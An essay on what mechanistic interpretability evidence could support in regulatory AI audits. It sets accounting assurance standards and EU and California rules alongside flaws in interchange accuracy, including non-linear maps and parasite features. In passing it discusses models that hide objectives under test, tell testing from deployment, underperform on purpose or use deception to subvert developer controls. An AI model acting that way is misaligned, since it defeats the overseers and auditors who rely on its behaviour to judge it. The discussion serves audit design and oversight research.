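# What Mechanistic Evidence Could Count as Sufficient in a Regulatory Model Audit

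## Audits, sufficient evidence and the inside of a model

An audit of an AI model is an independent examination of whether the model meets a stated requirement. Most of the evidence in such audits is behavioural, meaning that the auditor gives the model inputs and studies its outputs. Mechanistic evidence is about the computations inside the model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning, collect it by examining the numbers that parts of a neural network pass to one another as the network turns an input into an output. They try to work out which parts produce a given behaviour and how.

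Regulators have a reason to want mechanistic evidence, because some of the properties that worry them might not show up in test outputs. One example is a hidden objective that affects a model's behavior only outside testing. A measurement inside the model could in principle detect such a property. It is harder to say whether a regulator could pass or fail a model based on that measurement. The answer depends on how much evidence is enough and how good it must be, which auditors outside AI have studied for a long time.

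### The parts of an audit

Following a recent MIT Press book, *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) describes an AI audit as a systematic evaluation of a system against the claims, expectations or standards that apply to it. Accountants define the parts of such an evaluation more exactly. The international standard ISAE 3000 governs assurance work on subjects other than past financial figures, such as a company's sustainability record, and is probably the closest template for an audit of an AI model. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2022) is a national edition of it. Every engagement under the standard has at least three parties: a responsible party, a practitioner and the intended users of the report. For an AI model, these would be the developer, the auditor and the regulator. The practitioner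 gathers evidence on how the subject measures up against criteria, which are benchmarks the users can inspect, and gives a written conclusion.

Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot refuses at least 99% of requests for help with burglary. The criterion must define what counts as a refusal and which requests go into the sample. The transcripts are the evidence. Someone outside the chatbot team should read them, because a product team that checks its own product is, in Diakopoulos's terms, doing an evaluation, not an audit.

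ISAE 3000 requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A criterion is reliable if different practitioners who apply it in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) argues that an audit is worth commissioning only because two auditors would reach the same conclusion. Vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify as criteria, so a requirement that a model's reasoning be "transparent" would fail before anyone had collected any evidence.

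If suitable criteria exist for only one aspect of a subject, the standard lets the practitioner report on that aspect alone, though the report may need to make clear that it does not cover the rest. An auditor might have a suitable criterion for a narrow statement about a model's internals but none for whether the model is "safe".

### When evidence is enough

IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), the Irish regulator's edition of the ISA 500 standard on audit evidence, requires auditors to obtain "sufficient appropriate" evidence. Sufficiency is a measure of the evidence's quantity, and appropriateness is a measure of its quality, which depends on relevance (whether the evidence bears on the conclusion) and reliability (whether the auditor can trust it). Auditors are likely to need more evidence when the risk of a misstatement is higher, and they need less when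 the evidence is better. But more evidence may not make up for poor quality, so repeating a badly aimed test thousands of times adds little.

The aim is to reduce audit risk to an acceptably low level. Audit risk is the chance that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion when the accounts contain a material misstatement, so it covers false passes but not false alarms. ISA 500 sets no number for "acceptably low" and leaves it to professional judgment. That may be workable in accounting, where auditors rarely have to question whether a procedure such as counting warehouse stock measures what it is meant to measure. With measurements inside a neural network, this is often the main doubt.

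Several of the detailed audit rules carry over well to models. Inspecting a share certificate gives an auditor direct evidence that the asset exists, but not necessarily of its ownership or value. An auditor who relies on an expert engaged by the client must assess that expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity, to the extent that the expert's work matters to the audit. A developer's own interpretability team would be in much the same position as that expert. Consistent evidence from different sources, or of different kinds, ordinarily gives more assurance than the same items taken singly, so a behavioural test and an internal measurement that agree give more assurance together than either does alone. If they conflict, the auditor has to change or add procedures until the conflict is resolved, and cannot simply report the more convenient result.

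These rules are under revision. The international standard-setter published a new draft of ISA 500 in August 2026, with comments open until 15 December (IAASB, *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response*, 2026). According to the Australian standard-setter's summary, AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), auditors would have to evaluate the relevance and reliability of information, which they now only have to "consider", and would judge reliability by attributes such as accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. Under the draft, information becomes audit evidence only after the auditor has applied procedures to it. A score that a developer computed on its own model would therefore not be audit evidence until the auditor had tested it.

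ISAE 3000 also distinguishes two strengths of conclusion. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. ICAEW's *Assurance opinions on ESG metrics under ISAE 3000 (Revised)* explains that the practitioner then states the conclusion in positive form, saying that, based on this work, the subject meets the criteria. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts more risk, and reports only whether anything came up that suggests a material misstatement.

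Interpretability's immaturity does not by itself justify starting with limited assurance. Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants edition, a subject that is unfit for reasonable assurance because nobody can measure it consistently is also unfit for limited assurance. Nor may a practitioner switch to limited assurance because they failed to find enough evidence for reasonable assurance. But even reasonable assurance does not require proof, since evidence will ordinarily be "persuasive rather than conclusive".

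Decision-grade evidence, a term that does not come from the accounting standards, is evidence whose error rates, reproducibility and scope the auditor knows well enough to settle an approval decision. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites simple classifiers, trained on a model's internal activations, that caught 95–99% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%. Suppose that one response in a thousand is deceptive. Out of 100,000 responses, the classifier would catch at most 99 of the 100 deceptive ones and also flag 999 honest ones, so about nine flags in ten would be wrong. That might be acceptable for choosing which transcripts a human should read, but far too unreliable as grounds for refusing approval. The reported rates also come from particular concealment scenarios, and if they do not hold for the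 model under audit, the auditor does not know the classifier's error rate.

### Presence, bounds and absence

How much evidence is enough also depends on the logical form of the claim. One well-documented success is enough to show that a model has a capability. For example, a model that writes a working exploit for a piece of software has shown that it can, even if it failed a hundred times before.

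An auditor can check by sampling whether a quantity lies within bounds. If each test has an independent chance *p* of exposing a failure, the probability of *n* clean tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so after 3,000 clean tests the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand on inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural evidence sufficient, without internal measurements, both to show that a capability is present and to support bounds of this type, such as limits on demographic bias.

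Absence claims are where the trouble starts. Take the claim that a model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu point out that a model which conceals such an objective under test produces the same behavioural record as a model which never had one. Bayes' rule makes the consequence exact. Write *H* for "the model has a hidden objective" and *C* for a clean test record:

odds(*H* given *C*) = prior odds(*H*) × P(*C* given *H*) / P(*C* given not-*H*)

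Assume that a model without the objective always tests clean, so that the denominator is 1. Assume also that a model with the objective conceals it throughout the testing with probability *q*, and that otherwise each test exposes it with probability *r*. Then

P(*C* given *H*) = *q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)ⁿ

More testing shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged. If the auditor begins with a 1% suspicion and *q* is one half, no number of clean tests will bring the suspicion below about 0.5%. If *q* is close to 1, the auditor learns almost nothing from the tests. The auditor does not know *q* and cannot safely assume that it is tiny. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models from several developers distinguished test settings from deployment.

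Financial auditing has a similar asymmetry. Under ISA 500, questioning the client's staff may produce evidence of a misstatement, but inquiry alone ordinarily cannot provide sufficient evidence that there is none, since the person answering may have something to hide.

Claiming a ceiling on a dangerous capability is more like claiming an absence than an ordinary bound, because the evaluator has to show that the model *cannot* do better than it did. A low score might equally come from clumsy prompting or deliberate underperformance. This is presumably why Seth and Sankarapu count "bounded catastrophic capability" among the claims that behavioural tests cannot support, although they accept such tests for narrower capability bounds.

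The same arithmetic applies to mechanistic evidence. Let *m* be the probability that an internal measurement misses a hidden objective when one exists. A clean reading then multiplies the odds of a hidden objective by roughly *m*, which helps only if *m* is small and somebody has measured it. Mechanistic evidence is attractive because *m* might have little to do with *q*, since a model that controls its outputs does not necessarily control its activations. If *q* is one half, *m* is one tenth and the two are independent, the 1% suspicion would fall to about one in 2,000. But an auditor would have to establish that independence. Seth and Sankarapu describe mechanistic evidence as needed for absence claims but stop short of calling it sufficient, because they think the field is not yet mature enough to close the gap alone.

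### Four ways of looking inside

All the techniques below work on activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes at each layer as it processes a particular input.

A **probe** is a simple classifier that predicts some property from those numbers. The researcher collects activations from inputs with known labels, such as refused and accepted requests, and fits weights *w* and an offset *b* so that the score *w*·*h* + *b* separates the two groups, where *h* is the activation vector. In one study that Seth and Sankarapu cite, researchers applied a probe for refusal to large reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The refusal signal dropped sharply partway through the reasoning, before the output phase, so someone reading only the outputs would not have seen the drop.

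The usual objection to probes is that they detect only correlation. A probe may be able to read a property from the activations even if the network doesn't use that property. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends following any probe with a causal intervention.

**Activation patching** is the standard intervention. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one, copies the activation of a single component from the clean run into the corrupted run, and checks how far the original behaviour comes back. Lan and colleagues write the score for component *k* as

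Δ(*k*) = *F*(corrupted run with *k* patched) − *F*(corrupted run)

where *F* is some measure of the behaviour. Take the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a language model should complete with "Mary". In the corrupted version Mary gives the drink, so the right answer becomes "John". Let *F* be the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John", and suppose that *F* is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. If patching one component lifts *F* from −3 to 1, then Δ is 4 out of a possible 6, and that component apparently carries much of the information about who gave what to whom. (Interchange accuracy, the share of such swaps after which the output matches the prediction of a hypothesised algorithm, builds on the same operation.)

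The number depends on the researcher's choices. A different corrupted prompt can change the result or push the network into states it never reaches in normal use. Measuring *F* in probabilities instead of raw scores can reverse the ranking of the components.

A **circuit** is a set of components and connections hypothesised to produce a behaviour. Mahale worked with the same Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, an old and very small language model. It has 144 attention heads, which move information between word positions, and 12 larger processing blocks, and Mahale counts 32,491 connections among them. The median circuit in these experiments kept 200 of these, or about 0.6%. To defend such a circuit, a researcher has to show that it closely reproduces the full model's behaviour. Lan and colleagues add a minimality condition, which requires that removing any one component makes the match worse.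 Without this condition, a researcher could add components until the circuit contained nearly the whole network and explained nothing.

In a **before-and-after-training comparison**, the auditor applies the same measurement to a model before and after training. For example, a developer might train a model to stop giving instructions for making a toxin, and the model might then refuse every such request. The auditor would run the same probe for the relevant chemistry on both versions. If the probe detects the information equally well in both, the training has probably changed the model's outputs without removing the knowledge, so a user who gets around the refusal may still reach it. Seth and Sankarapu want outside evaluators to receive such comparisons, along with probes and patching, as an extension of the access that developers already grant voluntarily.

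### What an auditor can reach

Each technique requires some form of access from the developer, and the usual terms for these forms come from Casper and colleagues' *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, for example some of the activations. White-box access provides the full parameters, so the auditor can run, alter and retrain the model. Outside-the-box access covers material such as training data and documentation. Diakopoulos points out that an auditor can much better assess whether further training would remove a model's guardrails if they have the weights, because they can try that training themselves.

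A probe requires activations and labelled examples. Patching also requires writing activations back into a running model, and circuit analysis requires doing this for thousands of components. A before-and-after comparison requires the developer to have kept the earlier version and be willing to share it. An auditor with only black-box access cannot use any of these methods.

Seth and Sankarapu arrange the levels on a single scale. For each rule, they compare the access its evidence would require with the access outside evaluators routinely get, and they call the shortfall the audit gap. The baseline is the voluntary agreements of 2024 and 2025 between developers and a handful of evaluators (the UK AI Security Institute, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI). It excludes one-off arrangements, so their coding understates the best access anyone has had. They concede that the coding is partly normative,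 since somebody has to decide what an evaluator should be able to expect.

In accounting, ISA 500 allows an auditor to treat a client's refusal to provide information as evidence. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner who believes that the client's restrictions would prevent any conclusion must decline the engagement, unless the law requires accepting it. By that rule, an auditor with only black-box access should decline to certify that a model has no hidden objective.

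### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed of the current laws. Its heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems, which are those used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and those built into regulated products under Annex I. Providers of these systems must go through a conformity assessment, which the Act defines as the process of demonstrating whether its requirements for high-risk systems have been fulfilled (current definition reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This is the Act's nearest equivalent to an audit, though for most Annex III uses the provider carries it out without an outside body.

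The provider's technical documentation must follow the European Commission's *Annex IV*. Point 2(b) covers design specifications, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and what the system "is designed to optimise for". Point 2(e) requires an assessment of human oversight measures, including the "technical measures needed to facilitate the interpretation" of the system's outputs by deployers, the organisations that use it.

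Mahale treats mechanistic interpretability as the obvious source for such documentation, but Annex IV does not settle whether "general logic" means the procedure a network learned or the design its engineers chose. The two are the same in a hand-written program, but the engineers of a trained network choose its architecture and training objective without writing the procedure it learns. One provider could therefore describe the architecture and objective and have a fair claim to have met point 2(b), while another could read "general logic" as the learned procedure and submit a circuit.

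The articles behind the annex are no more specific. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 14(4)(c) requires that human overseers be able to "correctly interpret" that output. Seth and Sankarapu observe that this requirement does not set a fidelity threshold or a method for checking. They think a provider could technically satisfy it with a saliency map, which shows the parts of an input that most affected the output, even though such a map does not support a strong claim about what the model computed.

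Article 86 entitles people to an explanation from the deployer when certain decisions about them rest on an Annex III system. The amended text, as Mahale quotes it, calls for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Explaining the system's role might sometimes require an account of the model's internals, but often it would not.

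General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, are covered by a separate chapter. Article 55 requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that providers may sign to show compliance. The code's safety and security chapter commits signatories to state-of-the-art evaluations. The examples it gives, such as question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps a human user, are mostly behavioural. The chapter sets no pass mark for any measurement of a model's internals.

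California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies on disclosure. Large developers of frontier models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents to the state. These incidents include a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls, which is close to the hidden properties that interpretability researchers look for, but developers have to report it only after it happens. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have introduced third-party safety determinations. Seth and Sankarapu, who survey 21 governance instruments, complain that SB 53 kept the claims about catastrophic risk but dropped the means of verifying them.

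In the summer of 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed the high-risk rules and left Annex IV unchanged. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the regulation did not defer the duties on general-purpose models. The remaining European dates below follow the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

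| Provision | Duty | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Annex IV, points 2(b) and 2(e) | Provider documents the system's logic and the aids to interpreting it | 2 December 2027 (Annex III uses); 2 August 2028 (Annex I products) |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14(4)(c) | Provider makes outputs interpretable for deployers and overseers | The same two dates |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Provider evaluates general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
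| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer explains a decision to the person affected | 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developer publishes its framework and reports incidents | 1 January 2026 |

The European right to an explanation already applies, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so how much the right covers until then is open to debate. High-risk systems already on the market by then will mostly be exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

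None of these provisions names a mechanistic method or sets a threshold for one. Annex IV leaves the choice of metrics to the provider, who must describe the ones used and explain in point 4 why they are appropriate. On paper, the Commission's AI Office may now order operators of the AI systems it supervises directly to provide access and explanations, and it may appoint independent experts and auditors to help. The Act leaves details such as what those auditors should measure to harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards bodies write to accompany a law. Those standards are late, and the text in the Official Journal of the European Union gives their delay as one of the reasons for the postponement. If a mechanistic criterion ever enters European conformity assessment, it will probably be through these standards.

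## What interchange accuracy measures and what a high score proves

Interchange accuracy depends on several choices, one of which can push it to 100% for a network that has learned nothing. A standards body that wanted a pass mark for a model's internals would still probably look at it first, because it is a percentage, it comes from causal interventions and not only from correlations, and researchers can compute it for any network and any algorithm the network might be running. A provider could state in its technical documentation that its model follows a certain procedure with an interchange accuracy of 92%, and an inspector could check that figure against a threshold.

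### The definition

Interchange accuracy comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which defines when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system, such as a neural network. The theory treats both the algorithm and the network as causal models, which are sets of variables where each depends on earlier ones. The network's variables are its activations, while the algorithm's variables have meanings a person can state, such as "the first two objects are equal".

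Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, define the relation through a function *τ* that translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. Let *I* be an intervention that sets some activations to chosen values. The algorithm *A* is an abstraction of the network *N* if, for every input *x* and every such *I*,

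*τ*(*N* run on *x* under *I*) = *A* run on *τ*(*x*) under *τ*(*I*)

Intervening on the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. Ordinary testing checks only the case with no intervention. Two programs can give the same answer to every question but work differently, and interventions can reveal the difference.

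Nobody can try every intervention, so researchers take the replacement values from other inputs. In an interchange intervention, the researcher picks a base input *b* and a source input *s*, and runs the network on *s*. They record the part of the network's state that the alignment map assigns to some variable *V*. They then run the network on *b*, overwrite that part with the recorded values, and let the network finish. The same swap in the algorithm gives the predicted output. For one variable and a set of *n* inputs,

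interchange accuracy = (number of pairs (*b*, *s*) for which the two outputs agree) / *n*²

If *b* and *s* are the same input, the swap replaces a value with itself. The network gives its usual answer and the algorithm gives the correct one, so the score on these pairs is the network's ordinary accuracy. Interchange accuracy extends ordinary accuracy to situations that no single input could produce. But a random sample rarely includes identical pairs, so a network could score well on sampled swaps while doing badly at the task.

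### One swap by hand

The main example in Geiger and colleagues' paper is the hierarchical equality task. The input is four objects, and the answer is

*y* = (*x*₁ == *x*₂) == (*x*₃ == *x*₄)

where "==" gives true if the two sides are equal and false otherwise. The answer is true if both pairs match or if neither does. One natural algorithm computes *V*₁ = (*x*₁ == *x*₂) and *V*₂ = (*x*₃ == *x*₄), then compares them. Another computes only *V*₁ and does the rest in a single step. A third carries *x*₁ forward unchanged and leaves all the comparing to the end. All three are always right, so no behavioural test can tell them apart.

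For the base input (A, A, B, C), *V*₁ is true and *V*₂ is false, so *y* is false. For the source input (D, E, F, F), *V*₁ is false and *V*₂ is true, so *y* is again false. If the base's *V*₁ is replaced with the source's, both variables are false and therefore equal, so the algorithm predicts true. The swap counts as a success only if the network also outputs true after the researcher overwrites the matching activations with those from the source. Because the network outputs false for each input alone, the swap can't succeed if the network just repeats one of those outputs.

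Many swaps are easier to pass than this one. If the source had been (D, D, F, F), *V*₁ would have been true in both inputs. The predicted output would have stayed false, so the network would have passed even if the swap had no effect on it.

### Scoring 1,000 swaps

Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 swaps of *V*₁ on randomly drawn pairs, and the network agrees with the algorithm on 920. The score is 92%, with a standard error of √(0.92 × 0.08 / 1,000), or about 0.86 percentage points. This gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 90.3% to 93.7%.

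The chance level is 50%. A swap with no effect would also score 50%, provided that the network solves the task and each equality holds in half the inputs, because the source and base then have the same value of *V*₁ in half the pairs. A score of 92% is 42 points above chance, or 84% of the distance from chance to a perfect score.

Suppose the auditor applies the same procedure to a null model, an untrained network of the same design, and it scores 80%. The margin shrinks to 12 points, which is 60% of the 20 points between the null score and a perfect score. The null score also has sampling error, and if it too comes from 1,000 swaps, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 to 15 points. The audited network still clearly beats the null model, but most of what looked like evidence of a mechanism can be obtained without any training.

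The interval also assumes independent pairs, so an auditor who builds 1,000 pairs from only 50 inputs has less information than 1,000 independent pairs would provide. Because 92% is an average, the 80 failures might be scattered at random or might all involve one type of input. If they all involve one type, the algorithm would be the wrong description for that type.

### How researchers find the alignment map

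None of this can start until someone decides which part of the network stands for *V*₁. The obvious approach is to assign each variable its own group of neurons, but Geiger and colleagues show on a tiny network why that can fail. The network computes "*x*₁ and *x*₂" from two inputs that are each 0 or 1. Its two hidden neurons hold

*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂ and *h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

and it outputs true if *h*₁ + *h*₂ exceeds 1.8, which happens only for the input (1, 1). Assign *x*₁ to the first neuron, and take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. The algorithm predicts true, since the swapped *x*₁ and the original *x*₂ are both 1. In the network, *h*₁ becomes 0.60 while *h*₂ stays at 0.94. The sum is 1.54 and the output is false.

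The two neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If the researcher rotates the hidden state back, swaps the first coordinate and then restores the rotation, the neurons hold 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the output is true. The same network fails under one alignment map and passes under the other.

Real networks have thousands of activations, and nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, learns it. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of coordinates to reserve for each variable, and starts with an arbitrary rotation *R*. For each training pair, the computer rotates both hidden states, copies the reserved coordinates from source to base, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. It then compares the output with the algorithm's prediction and adjusts *R* slightly to reduce the error, leaving the network's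 weights unchanged.

On the hierarchical equality task, a learned rotation reached 100% interchange accuracy in the first layer of a three-layer network for the algorithm with both equalities. The best assignment of whole neurons found by brute-force search scored 60%. The rotation reached only 57% and 50% in the second and third layers, and for the algorithm that carries *x*₁ forward it stayed near 50% in every layer. Geiger and colleagues measured these scores on the training data and reported the best of three runs, which weakens them as evidence of where the network computes the equalities and which algorithm it uses.

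Even a genuine score of 100% can mislead about what the network represents. The same paper reports a perfect score for a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The algorithm it was tested against had a variable for whether one word entails another, as "taxi" entails "car". When the researchers further split the part of the model's state matched to this variable, they found little more than the identities of the two words. The variable correctly described the effect of the swaps, but the network had apparently stored the two words rather than whether one entails the other.

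A second worry is that the search trains the map to increase the same agreement that the score measures, so part of a high score may come from the search. Geiger and colleagues tested this by running the search on untrained networks. Scores stayed at chance for small networks but rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They concluded that the method "cannot construct entirely new behaviors from random structure", but this conclusion depends on the map being a rotation.

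### The theorem

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any invertible function. They proved that a map with perfect agreement then exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
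2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each variable of the algorithm its own place, with at least one neuron per layer to spare.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof builds the map layer by layer. Because every input produces distinct activations, a complicated enough map can recover the input from them, compute the value of *V*, and put that value in its own coordinate. The spare coordinate keeps the rest of the information. After a swap, the coordinates form a combination that no ordinary input produces, so the proof can pair that combination with any activations that make the later layers give the algorithm's answer. Each combination can have its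 own activations because there are countably many combinations and uncountably many suitable activations. Without a swap, the activations can't be chosen this way, so the proof relies on Assumption 5.

The map in this proof carries out the algorithm by itself. The network only has to keep a record of the input and be able to produce each output, which almost any network can do. Sutter and colleagues also prove that transformers, the design behind current language models, satisfy the second assumption with probability 1 before any training, ignoring numerical rounding. The third assumption can fail in theory but seems to hold for language models in practice.

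### Perfect scores on untrained models

A map that exists in a proof may be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn such maps. They replaced the rotation with a flexible but still reversible neural network and measured the scores on held-out test data.

The first experiments used small networks on the hierarchical equality task. With rotations, scores fell sharply by the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had reported. With the flexible map, scores were close to perfect in every layer. The earlier finding about where the network computes the equalities therefore depended partly on the use of rotations. The most complex maps scored above 80% even on untrained networks.

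Another of their experiments used a task with two logically equivalent solutions and trained each network to use one of them, so the researchers knew which algorithm was correct. With rotations, the correct algorithm scored essentially 100% and the wrong one about 75% in a network trained on the first solution. In a network trained on the second, the wrong algorithm scored about 65%. The flexible map gave both algorithms nearly perfect scores in both networks, so its scores could not show which one a network was using.

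The language-model experiment used the Mary-and-John task, in which the model must name the person who receives something. The hypothesised algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of small language models available at many stages of training, in sizes of 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learn the task. With the flexible map, the untrained models of every size scored 100%. The fully trained 31-million and 70-million models, which cannot do the task, also aligned with the algorithm, though less well than their untrained versions.

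A model that fails a task can still get a high interchange accuracy for an algorithm that solves it. The high scores come from pairs of different inputs, where the map can steer the output. On pairs of identical inputs, a swap changes nothing, so the score must equal the model's ordinary accuracy. An auditor who also reported ordinary accuracy would catch these cases with almost no extra work, but would not catch a network that solves the task by a different algorithm.

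### Existence and generalisation

One reply is that the theorem proves only that a map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues make this point themselves and call their construction a form of extreme overfitting.

Their own results partly support the reply. The theorem implies that a perfect map should exist for the algorithm that carries *x*₁ forward, yet the flexible map stayed near 50%. With 1.28 million training examples, it got no higher than 55% even on the training set. With 1,000 examples, it reached over 99% on the training set, presumably by memorising them.

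In the main language-model experiment, the flexible map worked even on an untrained model. No test sentence had appeared in the map's training data, but the names had. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 410-million-parameter model with separate sets of names for training and testing, the flexible map no longer worked on the untrained model. On the trained model it still scored 100%, and a rotation also scored reasonably high.

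This result is encouraging for an audit, though it covers only one task and one model. The method also works only if the auditor knows which input features the map could have memorised. This is easy with names in a template sentence. For a claim such as "the model checks whether a request is dangerous before answering", the auditor would have to decide whether to hold out topics, phrasings, languages or all of these.

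### Restricting the map

The other reply is to allow only linear maps, of which rotations are one kind. A linear map cannot recover an arbitrary input and run an algorithm on it, so the proof does not apply. The experiments also support this restriction. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, the flexible map scored nearly 100% at every stage, while the rotation's score rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. In some cases, however, even the rotation scored higher than the model's accuracy, which Sutter and colleagues take to suggest that linear maps may also learn part of the task.

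The restriction depends on the linear representation hypothesis, an assumption about how networks store information, and there is evidence against it for some concepts. Sutter and colleagues cite work in which language models represent days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. A rotation could miss a variable stored in such a shape. Under a linear criterion, a low score would then mean either that the network does not use the algorithm or that it stores the variable in a form the map cannot reach. The dilemma in the paper's title is that a flexible map can find an algorithm the network doesn't use, while a linear map can miss one it does use, and nobody has a principled way to choose how flexible the map should be.

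It also limits what a regulator could conclude from failure. If an auditor looks for a variable that represents a hidden objective and gets a score near chance, the auditor has shown only that they did not find one using this class of maps.

### The inert gender neuron

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt even a high score under a linear map, which a regulator could until recently have treated as fairly safe.

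They start with a thought experiment about a language model that handles English verbs correctly, so that it continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". They add one neuron to an exact copy of the model, which holds −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the copy behaves exactly like the original on every input. They then consider an absurd algorithm in which the subject's gender decides whether the verb is singular or plural, and the network plainly does not use it.

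A linear map can nevertheless make it look as if it does. Describe the hidden state by two numbers (*g*, *n*), where *g* is the new neuron and *n* is the state's position along the direction that controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values giving "are". "The man next to the counter" might be (−1, −1) and "The woman next to the counter" (1, −1), since both subjects are singular. For any linear map, a swap of one coordinate has the form

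new state = *h*(*b*) + [*r* · (*h*(*s*) − *h*(*b*))] *w*

where *r* is the direction from which the map reads the variable and *w* is the direction in which it writes the change. Let *r* be (1, 0), which reads gender, and let *w* be (1, 1), which writes to both. With the man as base and the woman as source, the states differ by (2, 0), the map reads 2, and the new state is (−1, −1) + 2 × (1, 1) = (1, 1). The verb becomes "are". The swap has made gender control the verb through a neuron that is connected to nothing.

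A rotation is more constrained because it must read and write along the same direction. In this example, it can at most move the state to (0, 0), which is exactly on the boundary. If the neuron held −3 and 3 instead of −1 and 1, the same rotation would move the state to (0, 2) and the verb would change. So rotations can also produce the illusion, but they need a stronger signal.

The paper calls the result a parasite feature: a variable that the alignment map assembles from one direction that separates the inputs and another, causally unrelated, direction that steers the output. The paper's theorem gives conditions under which an invertible linear map can always do this. Both directions must exist, they must not coincide, and

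*gap* / *spread* > (*max* + *δ*) / (2*d*)

Here *gap* is the smallest distance between any hidden state and the threshold at which the output changes, and *spread* is the widest variation within one class along the separating direction. *Max* is the furthest that any state lies along the steering direction, *δ* is the steering threshold, and *d* is the distance from each class to the midpoint between them. Roughly, the two classes must form tight, well-separated clusters, as they commonly do in trained networks. The version for rotations has stricter conditions, in line with the example.

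### Agreement and addition

Real models have no neurons added for this purpose, so Sutter and colleagues looked for parasite features in ordinary neurons. Their maps were slightly more flexible than rotations because they rotated the whole state and then applied a linear transformation to just two coordinates.

The researchers first tested the absurd gender algorithm itself. They trained maps on 400 pairs of sentences, tested them on 50 others, and measured how much a swap raised the log-odds of the intended verb form. In Pythia-1B, a model that handles number and gender correctly, the swaps had strong effects across layers, stronger than those with plain rotations. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best layer reached 2.83, which multiplies the odds by about 17, against 2.03 for a rotation. In GPT2-medium, the rotation did slightly better, with 2.53 against 2.46. Allowing only rotations may therefore not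 solve the problem, although the paper leaves open whether the rotation had found a parasite. For comparison, the slightly more flexible map scored 4.3 in Pythia-1B for ordinary number agreement, which the model does use.

Nobody would put the gender algorithm in an audit report, and an ordinary accuracy check would expose it, because the model does not write "The woman are" when no swap is made. The addition experiment is more worrying because the algorithm is plausible. When a person adds 27 and 64, the units sum to 11, so they carry one to the tens. A published benchmark for interpretability methods had proposed that a language model might use a carry variable like this. If the model does, and a researcher replaces the carry in 27 + 64 with the carry of zero from 18 + 11, the answer should fall from 91 to 81.

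Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, gets 99.1% of such sums right. Even so, rotations could not align it with the carry variable, though the slightly more flexible maps could. An auditor with a 95% threshold would probably have certified that the model carries the one.

The researchers then tested the same class of maps on a carry that changes the answer by 1, by 2, and so on up to 9, instead of by 10. Every version scored at least 96.6%. A carry of 7 makes no sense in arithmetic, so the high score must come from the map's ability to connect "these units exceed 9" with "make the answer larger or smaller". The score for the carry of 10 could have come from the same ability.

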